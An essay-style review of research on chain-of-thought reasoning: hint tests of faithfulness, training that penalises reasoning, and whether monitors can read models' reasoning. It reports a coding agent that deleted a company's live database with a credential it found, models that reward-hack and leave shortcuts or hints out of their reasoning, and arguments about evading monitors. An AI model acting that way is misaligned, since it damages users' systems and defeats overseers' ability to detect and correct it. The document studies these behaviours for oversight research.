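Kim and colleagues also trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to play Countdown. They rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format, but never for conversational wording. Over 250 rounds of training, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent. Question-and-answer exchanges and conflicts between views became more common in its text, while attempts to reconcile views barely increased. By round 120 the model was writing "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers".

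In a further experiment, they first trained some copies of the model on dialogues between invented characters and others on solutions written in a single voice. Both sets covered the same problems and reached correct answers. After 40 rounds of training for accuracy, the copies that started with dialogues solved about 38 per cent of problems and the others 28 per cent. With a different model, Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 rounds were 40 per cent and 18 per cent. A Qwen model that had not first been trained on dialogues eventually caught up with the one that had.

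These experiments are good evidence that reasoning text often has the form of a conversation. This form very probably comes from human writing, which the base model learned from before anyone rewarded it for accuracy, but Kim and colleagues did not test this by training a model on text without conversations. They also coded conversational behaviour in general rather than excuses or justifications in particular.

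The training experiment gives a reason not to infer the purpose of the words from their form. "Wait" stops another speaker in conversation, but the Countdown text had no other speaker, and training may have preserved the word because it led to more correct answers. Edwards and Potter would have to accept this possibility, since they hold that no word always performs the same act.

### Writing for a reader

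A model can produce several texts about one piece of work, and their likely readers differ.

| Text | Likely reader | How a reader could affect the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chain-of-thought | The company's researchers and monitoring software | Training that grades the reasoning, or habits learned from training on visible answers |
| Provider's summary | The customer | The training and instructions of the model that writes the summary |
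| Visible answer | The user | Training on people's preferences, and what the user has asked or said |
| Apology after damage | The person who suffered it | As for a visible answer, plus that person's demand for an explanation |

The visible answer is the clearest case of social action. Developers train models to give answers that people find helpful and harmless, so people's reactions have influenced the wording before a user types anything. The user's message can change it further. A model asked for the perimeter of the triangle will probably explain what a perimeter is to a user who mentions being ten years old, but probably not to one who mentions being a surveyor. Sacks would have recognised this as recipient design, at least in the finished text.

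If a provider's summary makes the reasoning sound tidy or confident, this may only reflect how the summarising model writes for customers.

Readers have the least influence on hidden chain-of-thought. Basic training does not grade its wording, and OpenAI has committed not to directly optimise the reasoning of its leading models, though researchers have graded the wording during training in some experiments. In a 2026 study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI found that current models mostly fail to reshape their reasoning when told to.

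This makes deliberate performance for a reader less likely, but it does not rule out recipient design. OpenAI tested instructions such as writing only in lower case. Sasaki's students stayed polite to her even though she had told them not to monitor their speech. People fit their words to listeners largely without trying, and training could likewise give a model habits of explanation that it follows without instruction and cannot drop when told to. To find out, researchers would have to vary who appears to be reading and compare the model's reasoning on the same problem.

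### Text without a listener

The absence of a listener doesn't by itself prevent hidden chain-of-thought from being interaction, because discursive psychologists have never required a listener to be present. Edwards and Potter treat writing as action too, and much of the dispute over Nigel Lawson's briefing took place in newspapers.

A study of medical records shows how writing can be an account even when its writer and readers never meet. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes Harold Garfinkel's work with Egon Bittner at a psychiatric clinic in California in the 1950s. Garfinkel and Bittner found that most of the files lacked important information, which made them a poor source of statistics. But staff who knew how the clinic worked could read the same files as an adequate record that it had met its obligations to its patients. The writers had left out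 what they could expect such readers to take for granted.

Conversation analysts have also asked what counts as an explanation from an AI system. *What "counts" as explanation in social interaction?* (Albert, Buschmeier and colleagues, 2023) stresses that people explain things *to* someone, and that both sides have to contribute. A listener may frown or ask what a word means, and the speaker tries again. On this view, an accurate description of how a system reached a decision may still fail to explain the decision to the person it affects.

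Procter and colleagues similarly distinguish *formal* accounts, such as minutes, which stay the same for every reader, from *situated* accounts, which speakers tailor to a person and an occasion. People can give a situated account while they act, as when a teacher talks through a sum on the board. Chain-of-thought can sound like the teacher's account, but it is closer to minutes in that a reader who opens the log a week later cannot interrupt.

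So text written without a listener may still be social action. Hidden reasoning can also have readers, since companies use software to monitor it for signs of unsafe behaviour. But the clinic's staff knew that colleagues might consult their files and wrote accordingly. With a model, researchers still have to show that an expected reader affects the text. Without that evidence, they can study how people use the reasoning as an account once they read it, but they have no grounds for saying that the model wrote it as one.

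### An agent's apology

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent had been working in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider, which turned out to hold the live data. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups. Railway later restored the data.

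Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent to explain. It wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had not understood what it was doing. In the part that the Australian Computer Society (ACS) quotes, it told Crane that "you never asked me to delete anything" and that it had "decided to do it on my own".

The agent's statement is neither an excuse nor a justification in Scott and Lyman's sense, because it accepts the blame outright, and it clears Crane, who had not asked for the deletion. In his own post, Crane also blamed the AI industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making them safe, and Railway for allowing the deletion without confirmation. He had customers to answer to and had contacted a lawyer, so he had good reason to point to causes outside his company, though he may still have been right.

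Some of the apology is easy to check. The log should record whether anyone asked for the deletion and whether the agent looked anything up first. "I guessed" and "I didn't understand" are harder to check, because they describe what was happening in the model before it acted. The agent wrote them afterwards, in reply to a question. An engineer who read the agent's instructions and the list of commands could have written much the same thing, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard the words are not evidence of self-knowledge.

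Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributes the confession's tone to the obsequious habits of chatbots. Training on people's approval could encourage a model to grovel. But a model could also have learned from the many apologies in human writing how people respond when someone demands to know why they broke something. One incident is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

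Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same log several times and changing who asks for an explanation: an angry customer, an engineer filling in a fault report, or someone who is glad that the old data has gone. If the explanation contains more self-blame when the reader is angry, the model is fitting its account to the reader. Researchers could also give the log to a model that had deleted nothing and tell it that the actions were its own. If it produced an equally full confession, Crane could have learned as much by reading the log.

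## What chain-of-thought leaves out: hint tests and training that grades the words

When Cursor's agent generated a confession to deleting a database, Crane could check parts of it against the log. A log is less useful for finding what a model leaves out of its reasoning, because nobody knows what to look for. Researchers get around this with hint tests, in which they plant the cause of the model's answer themselves.

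### How a hint test works

Suppose a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and the model answers A. The researcher picks a wrong option at random, say C, and asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model still answers A, or switches to B, the researcher excludes the case. If it switches to C, the researcher checks whether the chain-of-thought mentions the professor.

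After many questions, the researcher divides the number of switches that come with a mention (*M*) by the number of switches to the clue (*N*):

*F* = *M* / *N*

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the measure as the share of hint-influenced answers that the model's explanation attributes to the hint.

Some of those switches may have nothing to do with the clue. Models sometimes change their answers when someone asks the same question twice, and a few will land on C by luck. Their chains-of-thought have no influence to report, so counting them makes the model look more secretive than it is. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a correction for a similar problem, and it carries over easily. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the answer moves to the clue, and *q* the share on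 which it would have moved there anyway. The clue is then responsible for a fraction (*p* − *q*) / *p* of the switches, and the corrected rate is

*F*ᶜ = *F* ÷ [(*p* − *q*) / *p*], with a maximum of 1.

In an invented example, a researcher asks 200 questions with a clue, and 50 answers switch to the option it suggests. The chain-of-thought mentions the clue in 20 of those 50, so *F* is 40 per cent. When the researcher repeats the questions without the clue, 10 answers switch to the same options. So *p* is 25 per cent, *q* is 5 per cent, and the clue accounts for four fifths of the 50 switches, or 40. The corrected rate is 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent, assuming the model never mentions the clue when it switches by chance.

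A system can get a perfect score without its model explaining itself well. *A Removal Based Approach* describes a wrapper, software around the model that uses a second model to check whether the explanation credits the clue. If it doesn't, the wrapper deletes the clue and asks again. The answer then goes back to what it was without the clue, so no uncredited switches remain and the system scores 1. This helps someone who wants answers free of hidden influences, but the model inside the wrapper is no better at reporting them.

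### Results from 2023 to 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the design to Turpin and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

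In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint to test two models that, unlike those, had been trained to reason at length. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The chains-of-thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

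Young repeated the test on 12 *open-weight* reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions, some from general academic subjects and some from graduate-level science. For each question, every hint pointed to the same wrong option. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain-of-thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rates ran from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

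These figures are far higher than Anthropic's, but that doesn't show that models have become more open about using hints. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young's hints were blunter (one was an outright instruction to use a stolen answer key), his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the version of DeepSeek-R1 he accessed online may have changed. Comparisons within his study are safer. There, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 percentage points higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B.

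Young scored the same cases by a second method. Software searched each chain-of-thought for telltale phrases, such as "professor believes", and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Three other language models voted on the cases without a match.

| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
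| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint goes from second-lowest to highest, probably because the phrase search counts any mention of a hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model might write that the professor favours C, work through the anatomy, and conclude that C is right on the merits. It would then have mentioned the professor's view without giving it as a reason for the answer. A single "faithfulness rate" therefore depends on which of these two standards was used.

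Young's rates also lack the correction for chance, which matters most for hints that seldom work. One of his six hints added no words and only moved the target option to position A. It produced 186 switches in nearly 6,000 runs. If about that many answers would switch to the target under any hint, then 186 of the 650 switches attributed to the "earlier conversation" hint were due to chance, and its rate rises from 35.5 per cent to about 50, which would still be the lowest. This is a rough guess, since reordering the options may itself change some answers.

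### The reasoning and the visible answer

Reasoning models write two texts, and Young searched each of them for words linked to the hint. Averaged over the 12 models, the reasoning contained such words in about 87.5 per cent of cases and the visible answer in about 28.6 per cent. In a companion study, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 cases by where the words appeared:

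| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

On its face, this is strong evidence of recipient design. The professor or the stolen key appears in the chain-of-thought, which has no particular reader, but not in the answer to the user. One chain-of-thought by GPT-OSS-120B includes a plan to leave out of the final text that option D is false, "to avoid confusion".

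Most of the gap is due to the short answers the models gave. The prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and many of them replied with a single letter. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 447 of the 452 cases in which it followed the hint about the grader. In one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider and more vertical than the left, which made A correct, but it noted that the answer key gave C and chose C. Its visible answer was only "C", which left out the anatomy as well as the answer key, so the omission of the key isn't a sign of concealment.

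The word search is also more likely to find a mention in the longer text. It counts words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation" as mentions, and a chain-of-thought of four thousand tokens can easily contain one of these without referring to the hint.

Better evidence comes from visible answers that do give reasons. In one question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, the hint pointed to the claim that they are less likely to suffer encrustation, a build-up of minerals. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning favoured a different option, that diabetics get more infections, but its visible answer supported the hinted one. The argument it gave was that diabetics pass more urine, which dilutes the minerals and so reduces encrustation. Young found no trace of this argument in the reasoning. It closely resembles the explanations that people gave in the choice blindness experiment. On the same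 question, Step-3.5-Flash first cited "the provided answer key" and then "the given information", with no explanation of how anyone had obtained the key.

Young found these cases by reading about 60 transcripts and did not measure how common they are. DeepSeek-R1 is among the models that disclose hints more often. Its visible answers mentioned the hint 72.5 per cent of the time, and one included a plain statement that the professor's view overrode an inconsistency in the model's own working.

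The type of hint also seems to matter. Models that followed the professor named him in both texts 58.8 per cent of the time, while those that used the stolen answer key mentioned it only in their reasoning 62.7 per cent of the time. Mills would have expected this, because deferring to an expert is a respectable reason for an answer and using a stolen key is not. But each hint's average covers a different mix of models. DeepSeek-R1, which usually writes out its reasons, followed the professor on 328 of 498 questions, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale followed him only 82 times. Some individual models don't show the pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned the professor in its reasoning but not in its visible answer in 97.6 per cent of cases, and did the same with the stolen key in 92.7 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint of any type in a visible answer. These models appear to leave respectable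 and shameful reasons alike out of their visible answers.

Young suggests that the gap comes from training that rewards correct final answers, which lets the model use the hint in its reasoning and leave it out of the visible answer. He calls this a hypothesis, but a reward for picking the right letter gives the model no reason to omit the hint, since the reward is the same either way. Training on what people like to read or on short answers would give it a reason. A fairer test of recipient design would ask for a full explanation in the visible answer and then vary who seems to be asking.

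### What a silent omission shows

In 11.8 per cent of Young's cases, neither text contains a word linked to the hint. The model may have hidden the hint's influence, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

The model may have had no way to state the cause. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that builds up, mostly unmentioned, during the reasoning. Each step would then favour C slightly more than it would have without the hint, and at no point would "I am following the professor" be a true description. People likewise can't say how they recall that seven fives make thirty-five.

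Alternatively, the model may be able to state the cause but usually doesn't, just as people leave out what seems beside the point. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. The model has to resolve a conflict in the text only when a hint contradicts its working. Similarly, people in conversation explain an unusual gift but seldom an ordinary one. The model might also have solved many of the puzzles without the helpful hints, in which case it had little to report.

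Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80 per cent of the chains-of-thought left out the hint that had changed the answer. They then had each model answer every question 128 times, kept the attempts that followed the hint, and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 such attempts would mention it. For Google's gemma-3-4b-it and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90 per cent. For hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts barely raised the chance.

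A model could come close to the 90 per cent figure while rarely mentioning the professor. If it mentions the professor in only 13 per cent of its attempts, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 89 per cent. The figure shows that the model can name the professor, which counts against the idea that the influence can't be put into words, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only one chain-of-thought. The difference between hints is more informative, since it suggests that models can put a human recommendation into words much more easily than a pattern of squares. All of these counts depend on a language model acting as judge, and Zaman and Srivastava found that it missed about two thirds of the real mentions.

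They make a stronger case with a second experiment. They took chains-of-thought that a model had written with the hint in view but that didn't mention it, and placed them after the same questions without the hint. The model became more likely to give the hinted answer, so the hint had shaped the reasoning and the reasoning had influenced the answer. Similarly, a manager who likes an applicant's old school might read the rest of the application generously and then cite its strengths to justify the decision. Those strengths did influence the decision, but the manager leaves out why they looked so good. The share of the hint's effect that went through the reasoning varied a good deal by model, task and hint. When metadata listed the answer, most of the effect did not go through the written reasoning.

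Whether such a chain-of-thought is faithful depends on the definition. It fails the standard of Barez and colleagues, who require reasoning to disclose every critical cause, but meets a looser standard that requires only that the stated steps contributed to the answer. Under either definition, a reader still doesn't learn from it whether the model used a stolen answer key.

To show that a text is shaped to hide something, researchers need evidence that the model mentions a cause less often when mentioning it is penalized. Training can vary that penalty, but a hint test does not.

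### When training grades the words

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes a model can score well without doing what the developers wanted, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The model often mentions such a shortcut in its reasoning, which makes it easy to catch. An obvious response is to deduct points whenever the reasoning mentions one.

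*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During it, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

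If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46, while the ones the model wrote about fell only slightly, from 89 to about 80. The model therefore still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks after the training. The 61 per cent fall in vocabulary overstates how much disclosure was lost, perhaps because the model had also been using those words for shortcuts it considered and didn't take.

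Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence about the hacks themselves, which may have become more common simply because they were rewarded.

The model can learn to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning without planning to. An attempt that takes the shortcut earns points for the result but loses some if the reasoning admits this, so training makes the model less likely to mention it. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, similarly warn that such penalties, though meant to change models' behaviour, push them to hide bad intentions.

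The result bears on the earlier question of whether models can fit hidden reasoning to a reader. OpenAI found that current models mostly fail to change their reasoning when told to. Cheng reports that Gemini models are better at this than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model. But training can change what a model's reasoning contains even if the model can't do so on request.

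### Omission when nobody grades the reasoning

Models can leave a hint out of their chain-of-thought even when training doesn't penalise them for mentioning it. According to Young, the 2025 Anthropic study also trained models in settings where using a hint earned reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Yan and Hewitt tested this more systematically. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, rewarding one for doing what the prompt asked and the other for something else. In one task, the second model was rewarded for exceeding the prompt's word limit. In another, it was rewarded for preferring an answer written by Gemini over one written by Claude, when people had liked both equally. In the third, it was rewarded for writing code that passed only some of the tests. The reward depended only on the final output. They then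 used another language model to judge from the reasoning whether the trained model was pursuing the stated task or a different one.

The wrongly rewarded models broke the word limit or favoured Gemini at least 93 per cent of the time, and wrote faulty code at least 59 per cent of the time. The properly rewarded models did these things 5 per cent of the time on average. The monitor caught 18 per cent of the hacks. In the word-limit task, a model could write an answer three times too long after a chain-of-thought mostly about keeping it short.

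Yan and Hewitt have a simpler explanation for this than lying, which is that models write about what is in their prompts. The prompt included the word limit but not the reward, which had changed the model's behaviour without ever appearing as text. To test this, they had a language model look at outputs with high and low scores and describe what it guessed the reward was favouring. They then put the description into the prompt during training. The reasoning began to include lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor's performance rose by 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure.

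This remedy is useful because it works without anyone knowing the hack in advance. But it doesn't show that the model has learned to introspect. The model's reasoning followed the prompt both before and after the change, and the prompt now happened to contain the truth. Likewise, the people who rated the job applicant for Nisbett and Bellows were accurate about what influenced them when the real cause was obvious.

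Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a theoretical reason to expect stated reasoning to be biased as well as incomplete. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that breaking a safety rule earns a model 1 extra point, and that a monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 5 points. Breaking the rule still gains the model half a point on average. Baum argues that training will then favour models that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around. He argues that it can also favour motivated reasoning, which bends towards a convenient conclusion, even if nobody scores the reasoning, because a chain of thought that justifies the violation leads to more reward on average than one that takes the rule seriously. This is an analysis of incentives and doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

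### Reward and stake

A penalty on words resembles what discursive psychologists call stake. Callers to a child protection helpline choose their words to keep the listener's trust. The model in Google's run wrote less about its shortcuts after training that deducted points for mentioning them. In both cases, knowing the consequences of a different wording helps explain the wording used. The comparison holds even if the model had no plan, since people mostly manage blame without one.

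The comparison fails because the consequences come at different times. A caller can lose the listener's trust during the call, and can hear doubt in a question and answer it. The model was penalized during training, and when someone later reads its reasoning, what it wrote is no longer rewarded or penalized. Its omissions are therefore closer to a habit than to a witness's caution, and would continue even if the penalty no longer existed.

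The stake is also harder to find in the text. Edwards and Potter could argue that Connie's "rock solid" carried blame because Jimmy responded as if she had blamed him. A score is not that kind of response. A reader couldn't tell from the Gemini transcripts alone whether a model had learned not to mention shortcuts or had no shortcut to mention, and the word-limit models left things out even though training had not penalized their words. A researcher therefore has to know what the training rewarded before attributing an omission to stake.

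Researchers with access to a model's training can test how scoring its reasoning affects what it writes. Google could compare a run in which the scorer had access to the reasoning with one in which it did not. Neisser could only guess how much of Dean's testimony came from vanity, because he had no comparable account that Dean gave with nothing to lose.

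## When writing the reasoning is part of the computation

A hint test checks whether a model's words state the cause of its answer, but not how the model uses those words after writing them. The words become part of the model's input, so a number such as the 13 in the triangle solution can also be a step the model needs to get the answer.

### Layers and written steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer builds on the results of the layers below it. If we count each layer as one operation, a model with 48 layers can perform at most 48 operations in a row before it produces a word. A longer question doesn't raise this limit, because it gives each layer more words to process at the same time but doesn't add layers.

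Writing lets the model exceed the limit, because it can continue from a written word on the next run. With *L* layers and *n* words written before the answer, the longest possible chain of operations grows from *L* to (*n* + 1) × *L*. Korbak and colleagues call this use of chain-of-thought *working memory* and cite theoretical work showing that it makes a transformer strictly more powerful.

Suppose someone gives a model the number 7 and a rule: halve the number if it is even, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. They ask what the number will be after six rounds. The sequence runs 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26. It is hard to skip ahead, because each round depends on whether the current number is odd or even. Now imagine that the model's layers have room for two rounds. If it has to answer at once, it gets as far as 11 and must guess the rest. If it can write down the 11, the next run can start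 there and reach 17, and the run after that can reach 26. (A real model may know this sequence by heart, since mathematicians have studied the rule for decades. An experimenter would pick a less famous one.)

Each time the model produces a word, it can use the question and much of its earlier internal activity. It has to write something down only to get a result from its upper layers back to its lower ones. In the example, it has to write some of the numbers but never the rule, because the rule is still in the question.

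### Cutting, corrupting and resampling the text

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by changing them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) describe several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and the number sequence shows how they work.

An experimenter can cut the text short and have the model answer at that point. If the text stops at 34, three rounds remain, and our imaginary model will fail because it can do only two without writing them out. If the text stops at 17, only two rounds remain and the model will still reach 26, so the lines after 17 were not needed.

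Another test is to insert an error. If the experimenter changes 34 to 35, a model that works from the text will continue with 106, 53 and 160. A model that doesn't use the text will still answer 26, but so will one that corrects the error. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the text.

Paraphrasing a model's reasoning tests whether the model relies on the meaning of the words or on their exact form. Changing "34" to "thirty-four" should not change the answer. If it does, the wording may be carrying information that a reader can't see.

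Lanham and colleagues found that models' reliance on their written reasoning varied widely across tasks, and that larger models relied on it less on most tasks they studied. They also replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, which did not bring the same benefit. The content of the words therefore seems to matter, not just the extra processing that comes with more of them.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer version of the first test. It interrupts the reasoning at 20 evenly spaced points, makes the model answer immediately, and looks for the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer stops changing. Anything the model writes after that point could be justification for an answer that was already fixed.

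In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues stopped a model just before a chosen sentence and had it rewrite the reasoning from that point 100 times. They compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed sentences with a different meaning. One problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal (base 16) number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model was on course to answer 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal first. Across many problems, the sentences with the largest effects tended to be ones in which the model planned or backtracked.

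Resampling a line and inserting an error into it can give opposite results about how much the line matters. If our imaginary model rewrites the line after 11, it will almost always write 34 again, so resampling gives that line little importance. But changing 34 to 35 makes the answer wrong. The results differ because inserting an error tests whether later steps use the line, while resampling tests whether the model might have written something different there.

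A model's internal activity also depends on the text it has already written. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, sorted the steps in mathematical reasoning into types, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, and found patterns of internal activity that went with each type. When they blocked the model's access to its earlier reasoning, the pattern at the start of the next step changed. This shows that the earlier text affects how the model begins a step, but not that the final answer depends on that text.

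### Thinking aloud and writing things down

The student who credited his mother with his choice of Tide did so after naming the detergent, so mentioning her could not have influenced his choice, though the thought of her might have. Likewise, the confession that Cursor's agent wrote after the deletion cannot have helped cause it. The confession could still have affected what the agent did next, because it would have been part of the agent's input if the session continued.

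Speech during a task comes early enough to affect the result, and on the sociocultural view it changes the thinking. But on average, thinking aloud barely affects people's accuracy, presumably because someone who says a number aloud already has it in mind and would have continued from it silently.

A model cannot work silently through a task that needs more steps than its layers allow. Bürger and colleagues tested models on three difficult kinds of question, including medical diagnosis, and the models answered correctly much more often when they could reason in writing first. The closest human equivalent is long multiplication on paper, where the written digits hold results that the person would otherwise lose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes much the same comparison in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), suggesting that chain-of-thought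 be treated less as a narrative about the model's reasoning and more as "a scratchpad".

This complicates the discursive reading. When Connie called her marriage "rock solid", her words affected the people listening. A model's words can have an effect even without a listener, because the model later uses them.

### Tasks that need the writing

Most hint tests use clues that take almost no effort to follow. A model that reads "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C" can pick C without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to write about the professor. For this reason, one commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argued that the paper shouldn't greatly lower people's hopes for monitoring. The commenter was more interested in reasoning with many dependent steps, which a model might have to do in writing, such as working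 out how to act against its developers without getting caught.

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) made the argument more systematically. As Bürger and colleagues describe it, the paper separated tasks that a model can do without chain-of-thought from tasks that it can't. When a model doesn't need chain-of-thought, it may settle on an answer internally and then write a rationalisation, and Emmons and colleagues attributed earlier monitoring failures to this. When the model does need the writing to reach its answer, they argued, a monitor can read the reasoning that matters. According to Bürger and colleagues, experiments on such tasks by Emmons and colleagues, and one by Greenblatt and colleagues, found that monitoring worked perfectly or nearly so.

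METR tested the idea with harder clues. It gave models questions they could not feasibly answer on their own, along with clues to the answers, and had an automated monitor judge from the reasoning whether the model had used the clue. When a model needed chain-of-thought to use a clue, its reasoning "almost always" contained enough information for the monitor to tell, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025).

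This is good evidence that complicated reasoning is harder to leave out of the chain of thought than a simple influence. But making the reasoning visible is a more modest standard than faithfulness. If a model decodes a clue line by line and never describes this as cheating, the monitor can still detect what happened, which may be enough for someone trying to catch misbehaviour.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. This fits the argument, although a longer text also gives a monitor more chances to find something.

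Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to the argument. A hard task forces a model to put some of its reasoning into text, but other relevant reasoning may stay hidden. The architecture also doesn't force the model to use words in their ordinary sense. The model mostly does so because it learned to write from human language. Some harmful actions may also take little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with important work.

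They also separate necessity from *propensity*, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Much of what monitors catch today may come from this tendency, but a penalty for long reasoning, for example, might weaken it.

### Necessary text that leaves out a cause

A text can be necessary for an answer and still give a wrong account of how the model produced that answer. In the triangle solution, the model might use the written 13 to compute the final sum even if it recalled that number and never used the theorem.

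Reasoning that a model must write out to reach its answer can also leave out a cause of that answer altogether, as Bürger and colleagues showed. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, patient records with up to 22 facts each and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first, so it could not have been rationalising an answer it had from the start.

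To measure a fact's influence, they had the model diagnose the patient up to 2,000 times with the fact in the record and up to 2,000 times without it. They then estimated the minimum share of correct answers that the fact had influenced, using the same correction for chance as in hint tests. Another language model read each chain-of-thought and judged whether the reasoning actively used the fact or merely repeated it from the record.

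The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never listed either as a factor. In a second set of medical cases, it also listed the patient's sex and age as factors far less often than their measured influence warranted.

The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry seem to have most of their influence through the reasoning as the model writes it, even though the reasoning doesn't mention this influence. Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written *without* the fact, found the point where its answer settled, and added the fact only then. The patient's sex then had about 7 per cent of its usual effect and the thyroxine entry about 14 per cent. If the model had reasoned its way to a shortlist and let the patient's sex tip the balance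 at the very end, adding it late should have had much more of its usual effect.

This is less surprising given that the patient's sex stays in the prompt, where a transformer can use it for every word without having to write it down. The patient's sex might make one diagnosis slightly more likely to come up, or one test result slightly more likely to get attention. Notes on paper can be incomplete in the same way. A shopkeeper who works out the price of 17 items at 45 pence might jot down 315, 450 and 765. Those figures are part of the calculation, but they don't show whether the customer bought 17 items.

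Bürger and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask both whether a task needs chain-of-thought and whether the particular thing they are looking for needs it. They expect chain-of-thought to be reliable evidence of that thing when a model has to devote many consecutive runs mainly to it, as it might when planning a complicated deception. This is still a hypothesis, and they note that a model could do such work while writing about something else.

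Their evidence is limited to harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method also measures influence over many answers, so it can't identify which individual diagnoses depended on the patient's sex. A model could get a perfect score by always crediting every fact in the record, which would be no more informative than crediting none.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes chain-of-thought as an intermediate representation that a model learns because it helps produce the output. It can look like a complete account because people can read it, but training for correct answers does not reward completeness. The omissions therefore do not mean that the model was hiding anything.

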